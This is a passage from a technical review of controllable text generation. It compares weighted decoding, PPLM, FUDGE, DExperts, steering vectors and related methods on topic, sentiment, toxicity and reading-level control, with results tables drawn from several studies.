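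| Version | Negative | Positive | Average | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 34.8% | 3.7% | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 54.8% | 28.1% | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Hidden-state change only | 37.8% | 41.5% | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Full PPLM | 72.6% | 74.8% | 73.7% | 3.29 |
| Weighted decoding | 15.6% | 22.2% | 18.9% | 3.67 |

Weighted decoding's average score was no better than that of ordinary GPT-2. In the direct comparison, full PPLM scored 61.1%. Weighted decoding also had no overall effect on the results of a separate classifier, trained on other film reviews, which accepted 52.2% of the passages from weighted decoding and the same share of those from ordinary GPT-2.

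A short word list cannot explain this failure of weighted decoding. The actual cause may also have contributed to the method's lower score on topics.

The average also combines an increase in positive passages with a decrease in negative ones, as if the method had made the text somewhat more cheerful whichever sentiment the team requested. With only 45 passages for each sentiment, 10 of them judged positive and 7 negative, this pattern is suggestive at best.

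The multipliers probably differed too little between words. One more word seldom changes a classifier's estimate for a whole passage by much. If the estimate is 60% after "delicious" and 50% after "served", "delicious" gains on "served" by a factor of only 1.2. The team's rule had no setting to amplify such differences, as the high power in Air-Decoding does. The training data may also have mattered. Unlike FUDGE's predictors, this classifier learned from complete labelled sentences and then had to judge half-written ones. Both later methods steered successfully at the output, so the 18.9% applies only to one simple version of weighted decoding.

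Reranking helped much more here than in the topic experiment. It raised the hidden-state version's score from 39.6% to 73.7%, and reranking alone did slightly better than the hidden-state change alone. Dathathri and colleagues explain that ordinary GPT-2 already writes negative sentences fairly often, so reranking has some to choose from. In a third test, on clickbait headlines, the hidden-state change alone scored 33.3%, below the 36.3% of ordinary GPT-2, while reranking alone reached 48.9% and the combination 60.7%. In these data, hidden-state changes therefore do more than choosing among outputs for topics, but not for sentiment or clickbait.

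### Rerunning PPLM in 2022

PPLM's results were sensitive to the settings. The ICLR Blog Track post *PPLM Revisited* describes a 2022 attempt to reproduce some of them with the public code. The team tried to generate military text beginning with "The potato". With the settings unchanged, only one of three passages contained a word from the military list, and that passage read more like cooking. After the team raised the step size and the penalty for departing from the original model, all three passages contained military words, but none had a real connection to potatoes.

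This is a small test on an awkward request. Dathathri and colleagues had doubled or tripled the step size for such odd combinations. The public code also differs in part from the original experiment. According to its documentation, as copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the GPT-2 model and the classifier in the main folder are not the ones used for the paper's analysis.

In the reanalysis, a list of 50 machine-learning terms with no prompt produced vaguely technical text that was not about machine learning. A prompt about training a model on a dataset, with no list, kept the text on the subject. When the list was "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", most passages were about sport. The easiest way to raise a list's total probability is to raise the probability of its most common word. ICLR Blog Track reports that giving the rarer words more weight in the total moved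 the text toward technical subjects.

A further trial used hidden-state steering to favour the 1,000 most common English words, in the hope of making the text simpler. The share of those words rose from 61% to 79%, but four standard readability formulas gave conflicting results on whether the text had become easier to read.

### Weighted decoding in conversation

Dathathri and colleagues cited a study of chatbots when they described weighted decoding as hard to control and damaging to fluency. That study, *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), tested 28 versions of a small recurrent model that chats in the role of an assigned character. More than 100 crowdworkers evaluated each version by talking with it for six turns and then rating it on eight qualities, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers adjusted the scores for harsh and lenient raters.

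Their results for weighted decoding are more mixed than the citation suggests. The method was very good at suppressing repetition. Under ordinary beam search, 47% of the word pairs in the bot's replies had already appeared in its earlier ones. Penalties on repeated pairs and words cut this to under 1%, and people's rating of how much they enjoyed the chat rose from 2.29 to 2.82.

A moderate boost to rare words, meant to make the replies less bland, raised enjoyment further. At a weight of 4, enjoyment reached 2.96, though scores for fluency and making sense were slightly lower. At a weight of 8, enjoyment fell to 2.39, and at 10 one reply broke down into fragments of several languages.

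See and colleagues boosted a set of question words, the closest thing to a target list, to make the bot ask more questions. High weights produced replies such as "Who? When? How?", and negative weights discouraged harmless statements like "I'm learning how to knit". They dropped this version before the human evaluation and instead used a bot trained to ask questions at a chosen rate.

The researchers' most relevant test concerned replies that ignore what the other person has said. During decoding, they boosted every word according to its similarity to the partner's last remark, much as Keyword2Text later did with guide words, so nobody had to list the related words. Asked about going out for coffee, the unsteered bot mentioned playing the piano. With a weight of 5, the bot answered "I do, usually at starbucks", and with a weight of 11 it listed "espresso, latte, tea".

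| Weight | Similarity to the partner's remark | Listening | Making sense | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.21 | 3.70 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 3.13 | 3.41 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.90 | 3.12 | 2.42 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.49 | 2.63 | 2.06 |

The measured similarity tripled at a weight of 5, but the crowdworkers did not think the bot listened any better. This surprised the researchers, who had read 100 examples beforehand and judged the bot less likely to ignore the user at that weight. They suspect that crowdworkers forgive a bland, unrelated reply more readily than a slightly nonsensical one.

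### Being on topic and using unlisted words

Human raters can miss an increase in related words. They can also rate a passage as on topic when it contains few related words beyond the target list. One of PPLM's published samples, steered from "The potato" toward politics, is almost entirely about tax, and "tax" is on the politics list. The sample mentions a tax break, a tax on sales, and a plan to "tax its tax-free equivalent". A reader could fairly call the passage political, but mostly because of that one listed word.

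Annotators in the topic experiment judged whether each passage was on topic, and either listed words or related unlisted words could lead them to say yes. Dathathri and colleagues coloured the related unlisted words in selected samples but did not publish a count of them for any version's 420 passages. The 12-point gap is evidence that full PPLM kept to the topic better than weighted decoding at one setting. PPLM could have produced that gap by using more unlisted words or simply by fitting the listed ones into more passages.

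## Counting the related words that were not on the list

Yang and Klein made such a count in 2021, when they tested FUDGE. They used the same seven target lists, 20 opening phrases and size of GPT-2 as Dathathri and colleagues. They again collected 420 passages from each method, this time 80 tokens long. For PPLM, they reused passages supplied by Dathathri and colleagues from the version without reranking.

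### How the held-out lists work

For each word on a target list, Yang and Klein looked up its nearest neighbour in GloVe, the collection of word vectors that Keyword2Text also uses. They skipped any neighbour that contained a listed word or was part of one, such as "planets" for "planet". A passage scored one point for each different held-out word in it, however often the word appeared.

The held-out list for space has 16 words, including "cosmonaut", "lunar", "lander", "mothership" and "interstellar". "Galaxies" is also on it because it does not contain the exact string "galaxy". Some entries are poor choices. "Actress" came from "star", and "room" presumably came from "space". The list for computers includes "must", "little" and "cake", and the one for religion includes "Him" and "Help". Any model will sometimes use words like these, which adds noise to every method's score.

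The lists also miss many related words. "Rocket" would count in a passage about the military but not in one about space. In FUDGE's passage about "a mysterious ship", the word "ship" does not count because it is part of "spaceship", though "interstellar" does count a little later. The scores capture only a small part of the related vocabulary, so they are best used to compare methods.

### Fewer related words than with no steering

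In the next table, the grammar score is the average probability that a separate classifier gives to a passage being grammatical. The last column is again the share of different words.

| Version | Held-out words per passage | Grammar score | Perplexity | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 37.1 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 24.9 | 0.29 |
| Weighted decoding | 0.14 | 0.59 | 33.8 | 0.16 |
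| PPLM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 43.1 | 0.35 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 0.79 | 40.7 | 0.34 |

The fine-tuned version had extra training on passages labelled with a word that appeared later in them.

Weighted decoding produced about a third fewer held-out words than GPT-2 did with no steering. Over 420 passages, the averages amount to roughly 59 words with weighted decoding and 92 without steering. If each appearance were independent, the gap would typically vary by about 12 words through chance, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The true margin of error is wider, though, because related words tend to occur together.

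Boosting listed words can in principle make related words more common later in a passage, because each listed word changes the context. Here this effect was too weak to offset the probability that unlisted words lost on every draw. The samples suggest that repetition was the reason, since a passage that repeats one word has no room for related ones. One passage on politics includes the phrase "tax imports of imports from imports" and then repeats "imports" until the end, and one on computers keeps repeating "platform". Both words are on the target lists.

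Two other samples weren't repetitive but still missed their topics. The military sample is a satisfied customer's review that uses "company", "major", "service", "staff", "leave" and "peace", all from the military list. The space sample is about childhood obesity and contains no space words. A fixed boost was therefore too strong for some lists and too weak for others, as expected from the arithmetic.

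### The strength of the boost

Yang and Klein added 4 to the logit of every listed word, which multiplies its probability by about 55 before rescaling. Dathathri and colleagues had used 11. Yang and Klein chose 4 by trying several values on a separate list of 26 fantasy words, such as "dragon" and "ogre", with 60 passages for each, and counting the listed words themselves.

| Added to the logit | Multiplier | Listed words per passage | Different words |
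|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 1.90 | 0.04 |
| 16 | about 8.9 million | 2.32 | 0.01 |

Only a setting of 4 brought in the fantasy words without ruining the text, but on the seven real topics it cut the share of different words to 0.16. This is probably because ogres and dragons rarely fit after an essay opening, whereas the real lists include everyday words such as "state", "order" and "data". If the listed words already have 3% of the probability, a multiplier of 55 leaves each unlisted word with 38% of its original probability, but if they have 30%, it leaves only 6%.

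The score of 0.14 therefore comes from a single strength, which suited the fantasy list better than the lists in the test. Yang and Klein did not count held-out words at any other strength, and they tried nothing between multipliers of 7.4 and 55. A setting in that range, or a different setting for each topic, might have produced more related words than ordinary GPT-2. The experiment shows that plain weighted decoding can reduce related words over a whole passage, but not that it always does.

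### What readers thought of the same passages

Yang and Klein also paid crowdworkers to compare each method's passages with FUDGE's. Three people read each pair, marked which passages were on topic, and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Version | On topic | Fluency | FUDGE in the same pairing: on topic | FUDGE in the same pairing: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 16% | 4.11 | 78% | 4.30 |
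| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 24% | 3.95 | 76% | 4.22 |
| Weighted decoding | 49% | 2.50 | 75% | 4.21 |
| PPLM | 45% | 4.05 | 74% | 4.16 |

Readers judged weighted decoding to be on topic three times as often as ordinary GPT-2, although it used fewer held-out words. They also judged it on topic slightly more often than PPLM, which used more than three times as many held-out words. Evidently, listed words alone can make a passage seem on topic. But readers rated weighted decoding by far the lowest for fluency.

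Raters never compared weighted decoding and PPLM directly, so the four-point difference between them means little. The pairings may not have distorted the ratings much, though, since FUDGE's score stayed between 74% and 78% throughout. PPLM's 45% is also close to the 46.9% the same version received from annotators in 2019. In that earlier experiment, weighted decoding scored 35.7%, with a fluency of 3.48. The two experiments used different raters and comparison passages, but the results for weighted decoding fit a trade-off in which the stronger boost made more passages seem on topic and spoiled more of the prose.

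Weighted decoding's lower perplexity, 33.8 against PPLM's 43.1, is a misleading sign of fluency, because a passage that repeats one word is easy to predict. When Yang and Klein measured perplexity again with a different model, Transformer-XL, weighted decoding scored 7,802 and PPLM 38.7. Dathathri and colleagues had also reported a lower perplexity for weighted decoding than for PPLM, and repetition may have lowered it there too.

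### An output method that beat PPLM

FUDGE produced more held-out words than PPLM without using hidden states. The margin is modest. Yang and Klein report a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about one time in 25 if the two methods were equal. Even a tie with PPLM would matter, because if acting on the output were what kept related words out, FUDGE should have done about as badly as weighted decoding. It produced four times as many held-out words as weighted decoding did. The problem with plain weighted decoding is its weights, which are the same for "interstellar" and "butter".

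FUDGE also kept its lead over ordinary GPT-2 at other strengths, which are set by λ, the number of listed words that a passage is assumed to need.

| λ | Held-out words per passage | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 38.6 |
| 4 (main results) | 0.59 | 0.79 | 40.7 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 56.5 |

At λ = 2, FUDGE matched PPLM's count of 0.48 with a lower perplexity. This is the experiment's closest comparison at equal fluency, but it isn't very firm, because in the main results FUDGE has the lower perplexity under GPT and PPLM has the lower one under Transformer-XL. Yang and Klein also don't report PPLM's results across a range of step sizes, and a larger step size might have raised its count too.

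The GloVe measure may slightly favour FUDGE. GloVe places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and FUDGE boosts words that tended to come before listed ones in the GPT-2 passages used to train its predictor. These two kinds of relatedness probably overlap. PPLM relies on the arrangement of GPT-2's own output vectors, which may group words somewhat differently.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, also multiply output probabilities by a predictor's estimates. Their predictor learns from another model's scores for the relevance of finished passages, so the method needs no word list. People comparing pairs of passages chose the one from this method as more related to the topic 53% of the time and the one from FUDGE 32% of the time, with the rest tied. Kim and colleagues dropped the count of held-out words because their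 method had no list to hold words out from. They also copied the earlier success rates for weighted decoding, PPLM and FUDGE rather than retesting them, so their table adds no new evidence about weighted decoding or PPLM.

### What survives when the listed words are banned

The opposite experiment is to ban the words on a list and see how much of the topic remains. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) did this with toxic language. The researchers took about 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half, and had GPT-2 continue the first half for up to 20 tokens. Perspective, an automated scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimated how likely readers were to find each continuation rude or disrespectful, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as toxic.

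The word ban used a public list of swearwords, slurs and obscenities, and set the probability of any token that would complete a listed word to zero. A second method, vocabulary shifting, gave every token its own fixed bias, learned from toxic and non-toxic web pages. PPLM used a toxicity classifier to steer the model's hidden states. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic.

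| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 88% | 48% | 33% |
| Word ban | 81% | 43% | 27% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 80% | 39% | 31% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% | 5% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% | 9% |

Banning the words removed only about a tenth of the toxicity by this measure, so most of the measured toxicity came from language outside the list. The scorer probably overstated the ban's effect, since Gehman and colleagues note that such tools rely heavily on swearwords and slurs. A ban raises the probability of every remaining word, including other insults, but the experiment can't distinguish the insults added this way from those GPT-2 would have written anyway. It is therefore better evidence of how little of a topic a list covers than of how many related words a ban adds.

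Vocabulary shifting covered every token and still did little better than the ban. Its biases were the same in every context, and Gehman and colleagues report results for only one bias strength. Han and colleagues later got much better results with learned constant biases, so the weak result here may be partly due to how Gehman's team trained or scaled its biases.

Some of PPLM's large advantage must come from the smaller number of continuations it generated. Because PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 for each prompt, against 25 for the other methods, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If all non-toxic prompts were equally risky, drawing 10 instead of 25 would reduce ordinary GPT-2's 48% to about 23% without any steering. For toxic prompts, 88% would become 57%. Real prompts vary in risk, which makes the effect smaller. PPLM also ran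 on a larger GPT-2 and drew only from the ten most probable tokens, which excludes many rare words.

### Later tests on toxicity

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) gave PPLM the same 25 attempts and the same sampling as its rivals. They ran it on GPT-2 large, retrained its classifier for that model, and used twenty prompts to search for a good step size and number of moves. PPLM's earlier lead disappeared on non-toxic prompts, where it produced at least one toxic continuation 51.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the unsteered model.

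Their own method, DExperts, works at the output. It uses two further models, one trained on non-toxic comments and one on toxic comments, and reweights each candidate word by the ratio of the probabilities they give it:

p̃(w) ∝ p(w) × (p_nontoxic(w) / p_toxic(w))^α

With α = 2, a word keeps a quarter of its weight if the toxic model gives it twice the probability that the non-toxic model does. The ratio of the two probabilities depends on the text so far, so DExperts can make words less likely even if no blocklist would contain them. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the toxic model gives "her" a higher probability than "his", and DExperts makes "her" less likely at that point only. DExperts reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation to 12.8%, at about the same perplexity as PPLM. GeDi, another output method, reached 21.7%, with much higher perplexity. DExperts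 also worked on a version of GPT-3 that provided only its 100 most probable tokens, reducing the share from 51.5% to 11.1%.

PPLM did better in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), which Dathathri co-wrote. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, it reduced the figure from 44% to 25% for non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 76% for toxic ones. Generating up to four continuations and keeping one that a separate classifier judged clean reduced the figures to 5% and 31%. Changing hidden states can therefore reduce toxicity, but how much depends on the model and the settings, and choosing among finished continuations may reduce it more.

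These experiments weaken the 2020 table as evidence that steering has to happen in the hidden states, although they did not repeat the word ban. Output methods failed in that table with both a fixed list and fixed biases, but succeeded a year later when their weights changed with the context.

In a more recent test, described in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) ran DExperts on the smallest GPT-2 and drew one continuation per prompt. On the web prompts, steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to zero. On prompts that disparage minorities without using slurs or other obvious toxic words, 98.5% of the continuations were rated safe. That is encouraging for words outside any blocklist, but the ratings again came from Perspective, which may miss hatred expressed in ordinary words.

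Perspective has also changed, which makes older percentages hard to compare with newer ones. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the 2020 prompts and found 11,676 toxic ones, down from 21,744. Most of the steering methods they rescored kept their relative positions, so DExperts probably still ranks above PPLM. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on December 31, 2026. After that, anyone who repeats the word ban will have to score both the old and new continuations with another tool.

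## Trials on models of 2025 and 2026

Yang and Klein's counts of held-out words came from GPT-2, which can only continue a text. Newer models follow instructions, so a user who wants a passage about space can ask for one. The request changes the hidden states through the model's ordinary computation and can make "rocket" appear without a word list or steering vector. Other ways of steering toward a topic are now useful only if they work better than prompting or do something it can't.

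Most recent trials compare prompting with either boosting target words at the output or changing the hidden states, but not with both. The two most comparable studies, one of each kind, are by overlapping teams and use the same collection of news articles.

### Three rules for boosting a word list

Braun and colleagues wanted summaries that concentrate on one of an article's topics. They used NEWTS, a set of 3,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, each with two human-written summaries that focus on its two main topics. The topics come from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. LDA gives each word a weight in each topic, and the team took the 25 words with the highest weights as the target list, along with their variants. Two small open models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, then wrote summaries of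 80 to 90 tokens under three different rules:

1. Constant shift adds a fixed number to the logit of every listed token. This is plain weighted decoding.
2. Factor scaling multiplies the logit of every listed token by a fixed number.
3. Threshold selection changes a listed token only if its probability is at least θ. It then raises the token's logit to the highest logit in the vocabulary, plus a bonus β.

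Factor scaling has a basic flaw, which is that its effect depends heavily on whether a model's logits are mostly positive or mostly negative. Multiplying a negative logit by 1.5 lowers it. The sign of the logits makes no difference to ordinary sampling, because subtracting the same number from every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The next table shows the problem for the seven words that might follow "The children drew a". In the fourth column, every logit is 5 lower before the scaling. The last column uses θ = 3% and β = 0.

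| Token | Listed? | Before | Scaling by 1.5 | Scaling by 1.5, logits 5 lower | Threshold selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | no | 40.6% | 32.0% | 48.5% | 24.9% |
| cat | no | 24.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 15.1% |
| moon | yes | 14.9% | 32.0% | 4.0% | 24.9% |
| tree | no | 9.1% | 7.2% | 10.8% | 5.6% |
| rocket | no | 5.5% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| planet | yes | 3.3% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| comet | yes | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

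The same factor more than doubles the probability of "moon" in one case and cuts it by almost three quarters in the other. Braun and colleagues had this problem with their two models. Gemma's logits were mostly negative and Llama's were positive, so they had to use factors below 1 for Gemma and above 1 for Llama to encourage the topic. Factor scaling also damaged the summaries more than the other rules did.

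Constant shift raised all three of the team's topic scores. Similarity to the human-written summaries stayed stable, whether measured by shared word sequences or by meaning. MAUVE, which compares whole collections of text, was highest at a shift of 5, but each experiment used only 25 or 50 articles, so that peak may be noise. Shifts above 10 caused the collapse into topic words described earlier.

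Threshold selection worked best. Lowering the threshold θ steadily raised the topic scores with little effect on the measured quality, and the team recommends a threshold of 0.5% with beam search for Gemma. The rule does not change the model's output where no listed word is plausible, so it avoids forcing "moon" into a sentence about tax. It also needs less tuning, because a probability of 0.5% means the same thing in any model, while a suitable shift depends on the spread of the model's logits.

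None of the three rules changes the logit of an unlisted word, so whenever the listed words gain probability, the probability of "rocket" still falls by the same factor as that of "house". Threshold selection concentrates that loss where a listed word is already plausible, as CAT-PAW would with a plain list. Braun and colleagues did not count related words, so the net effect on whole summaries is unknown.

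### Steering vectors on the same articles

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025), published in the Findings of EACL 2026, studies steering through hidden states. It covers thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Besides topic, it tests steering toward positive or negative sentiment, toxicity, and simpler or more complex language.

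To build a vector for each of 50 topics, they paired a sentence describing the topic with a sentence about each of the other 49, recorded the hidden state at the end of each sentence, and averaged the differences. They then multiplied the vector by the steering strength and added it at middle-to-late layers while the model wrote a three-sentence summary.

The next table gives the topic scores for the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters.

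| Topic score | Neutral prompt | Prompt naming the topic | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic's share of the summary, estimated by LDA | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Top topic words present, by dictionary form | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top topic words present, by stem | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Share of tokens that match top topic words | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
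| Average | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The vector did no better than asking at strength 1 and much better at strength 2, but the summaries began to degrade severely at around strength 2. The clearest figures come from a check on readability steering, in which another language model rated the fluency of 250 summaries at each strength on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.98 without steering, 0.93 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength 2. Topic steering may degrade text at a somewhat different strength, but at strength 5 the text was so poor that even the topic scores fell.

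The decline had two stages. In the first, the summaries contained invented facts that suited the direction of steering. One article reported that people on social media had criticised the airline Finnair for its statements about flying over Ukraine after the loss of flight MH17. With positive steering at strength 1.5, the 1-billion-parameter Llama wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". In a human check of 25 summaries per setting, that model contradicted the article 4 times without steering, 9 times with positive steering and 10 times with negative steering. The corresponding counts for the 8-billion-parameter Llama were 1, 4 and 3.

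At higher strengths, the models repeated words closely tied to the steering direction. Toxicity steering produced the worst loops, repeating the same swearword every few words. Changing hidden states can therefore narrow a text's vocabulary as much as boosting a word list too strongly. This fits the theory of steering strength, in which a few tokens eventually receive all the probability.

Larger models withstood strong steering better, but they also responded better to prompts. Asking for a topic had little effect on the smallest Llama but worked on the versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For larger models, the team considers prompting and steering about equally strong. The two also worked well together on Gemma 3 12B, where a topic prompt plus a steering vector moved the topic scores further than either did alone and did little harm to the text at low strengths.

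The team also tried switching the vector off at any token where the hidden state was already further toward the target than the average training example. This is nearly the reverse of threshold selection, which acts only where the topic is already somewhat present. Switching the vector off in this way improved the text but generally weakened control, although the score for news topics hardly changed in the one model for which the team reports figures.

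### What the topic scores reward

Both studies rely on similar scores, most of which count the topic's top words directly. In the word-list study, the software boosted those same words, so a higher score confirms that the boost worked but gives no information about related words that the list leaves out.

Only the LDA estimate can rise when a summary uses words outside the list of 25, since LDA gives every word in its dictionary a weight in each topic. But the listed words have the highest weights by definition, so a summary that repeats "children" and "parents" can get a high estimate without using any other word about families.

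With the steering vector, the LDA estimate rose by a factor of 2.4 between the neutral prompt and strength 2, while the number of top words present, counted by dictionary form or by stem, rose by a factor of only 1.4. New words from outside the top group could explain the difference. So could repetition of the same few topic words, since the share of matching tokens, which counts every occurrence, doubled.

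The prompting results also show how easily a model can raise such scores by copying from the prompt. In the word-list study, Braun and colleagues put all 25 topic words into the prompt. The topic scores roughly doubled, but the measured quality fell, probably because the models tended to begin by repeating the instructions, including the topic words. The steering study instead used prompts with a short description of the topic, which had little effect on the smallest model's topic scores or on text quality.

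The two studies do not allow a direct comparison of their methods. One used 25 or 50 articles and the other 250, and they differed in models, summary lengths and the tokenizers used to compute the token score. The methods also share no common scale, since steering strength 2 has no equivalent among the logit shifts. Each team mentions the other kind of method as future work.

NEWTS would suit a proper comparison. LDA ranks the whole vocabulary for each topic, so an experimenter could boost the top 25 words and count those ranked 26 to 100, using the same articles, the same model and several strengths of each method. The steering vector would need some care. For a topic about families, the description mentions "children", "parents", "mother" and "birth", all of which are on the word list. A description can also contain lower-ranked words, which the experimenter would have to exclude from the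 count.

### Boosting a style instead of a topic

The best recent results for a boost at the output concern style. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWAI, which takes its weights from labelled texts. To make a model write simply, for example, it compares how often each token occurs in simple texts and in more difficult ones. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its odds in the two groups, divided by the estimated standard error of that logarithm so that rare tokens do not get high scores by chance.

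At each step, the software ranks the model's 100 most probable tokens by this score and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top 50. This multiplies the weight of each of those 50 by about 4.5, so each step is plain weighted decoding with a new target list. If the 50 tokens start with a combined 40% of the probability, each becomes about 1.9 times as likely, and every other token falls to 42% of its original probability. A word can become more likely without anyone listing it, as long as it scores well in the labelled texts and is already among the 100 most probable tokens.

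The main test used news articles that teachers had rewritten for learners of English at three levels. Llama 3.1 8B had to paraphrase an article at a given level, and GPT-4o judged which level the result belonged to.

| Method | Reading level, Llama 3.1 8B | Reading level, Llama 3.2 1B | Politeness, Llama 3.1 8B | Politeness, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 49.5% |
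| GeDi | 39.0% | 37.7% | 22.1% | 15.6% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 15.6% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 71.1% | 77.2% | 79.2% |

An and colleagues measured SWAI's large lead over prompting on base models, which have had no training in following instructions, so it is no surprise that asking for an elementary text barely beat the one-in-three rate of guessing. The comparison doesn't show that SWAI would beat a prompt to a chat model. When Braun and colleagues asked for simple language in the summarization study, the estimated US school grade of even the smallest Llama's summaries fell from 12.6 to 10.4, about the same as with a steering vector of strength 1.

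The comparison also includes no hidden-state method. GeDi and DExperts both act on the output. Their low scores on reading level may be partly due to the task, which has three levels, while both methods contrast a wanted style with an unwanted one.

Other checks support SWAI's result. Accuracy was almost the same when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the judge. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 78% of elementary, 63% of intermediate and 73% of advanced texts, but these percentages are rough because they are based on only 17 texts per level. When the model continued an opening of one or two sentences instead of paraphrasing an article, GPT-4o still recognised the intended level 78% of the time.

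When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens but kept the same bias, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they used the scores for advanced text to ask for an elementary text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. Whether intervening at the output worked therefore depended on the weights, as FUDGE's lead over plain weighted decoding also suggested for topics.

Fixed token weights probably work better for style than for topic. The highest-scoring tokens for elementary texts include "people", "very", "they", "because" and the full stop, and those for advanced texts include "being", "which", "while", the comma and the endings "ed" and "ing". Some of these are plausible in almost any sentence, so SWAI can make hundreds of small changes that add up. The word "comet" rarely ranks among the 100 most probable tokens unless the text is already about space, and SWAI would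 not boost it outside those 100.

A style token's meaning also depends less on context. "Very" is a sign of simple prose in an article on almost any subject, while a topic word such as "star" is ambiguous. The best bias was correspondingly small. Accuracy was 65% with a bias of 1.0, peaked at 1.5 and declined at 2.0 and 2.5. Yang and Klein had to add 4 to get any fantasy words into GPT-2's text.

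Another advantage of the reading-level texts is that each article exists at all three levels, so the subject matter mostly cancels out when the software compares the groups, and the remaining scores largely reflect style. The toxicity data had no such pairing, and its highest-scoring non-toxic tokens include "government", "million", "season" and "company". Using those scores to steer a model away from toxicity would also push its output toward news topics. The tokens scored as toxic include "woman" and "black", so the same scores could make a model avoid harmless sentences about people.

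A passage can match its target reading level without making sense. One elementary passage about the Amazon says that rainforests do not exist only in Africa, and then that there are others "in other parts of Africa". The judge checked the level of the language, and this passage is easy to read.

### Aiming a steering vector at one word

Researchers who steer a model toward a topic usually welcome gains for related words. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) treat such gains as a failure of precision in *AutoLexSteer* because their goal was narrower. They wanted a vector that makes a model write "bank" where it would otherwise have written "treasury", without changing unrelated text.

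The method is based on the game of Hangman. In one prompt, the model has to guess a word from the clues "money", "finance", "teller" and "account", which point to "bank". In the paired prompt, the clues are "money", "finance", "bonds" and "reserve", which point to "treasury". Both prompts include "money" and "finance", so most of what the two words have in common should cancel when the software subtracts one hidden state from the other. GPT-4o generated 500 such prompt pairs for each pair of words, and about 130 remained after automatic checks. The steering vector is the average difference over the remaining pairs.

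The four-word example from the discussion of hidden states shows why subtraction helps. The step along the gradient that raised the listed word "planet" to 67% also raised its neighbour "astronaut" to 27.9%. If the hidden state instead moves along the difference between the two words' output vectors, which is (0.5, −0.5), "astronaut" is at 23.6% when "planet" reaches 67%. That is slightly below its starting 25% but still above the 11% it would have under weighted decoding. A carefully chosen vector can therefore remove a neighbour's gain, but it does not single out one word completely.

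Wang and colleagues added their vectors at the twelfth of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers and tested 15 target words on unfinished sentences. Some sentences led naturally to the target, some to the word it was meant to replace, and some to neither. GPT-4o scored each completion from 0 (no shift toward the target) to 2 (a clear shift). For comparison, they took the difference between the model's input embeddings for the two words and added it at the same layer and strength.

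| Sentence leads to | Hangman vector: shift toward target | Hangman vector: rise in perplexity | Input-vector difference: shift toward target | Input-vector difference: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target word | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| Word to be replaced | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| Unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

The side effects were small. In unrelated sentences, the target hardly ever appeared and the text stayed almost as predictable as before. The effect was also modest in the sentences that matter most, those where the model had been about to write the word to be replaced. The average shift there was 0.66, which is below the score for a partial success.

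The simpler vector often caused confusion. After a sentence about moving public reserves, it led the model to write about the "bank of the river". Its contrast with the Hangman vector is a reason not to judge hidden-state steering by single-word vectors. Such a vector carries several meanings at once, but by the middle layers the model has used the surrounding text to select one.

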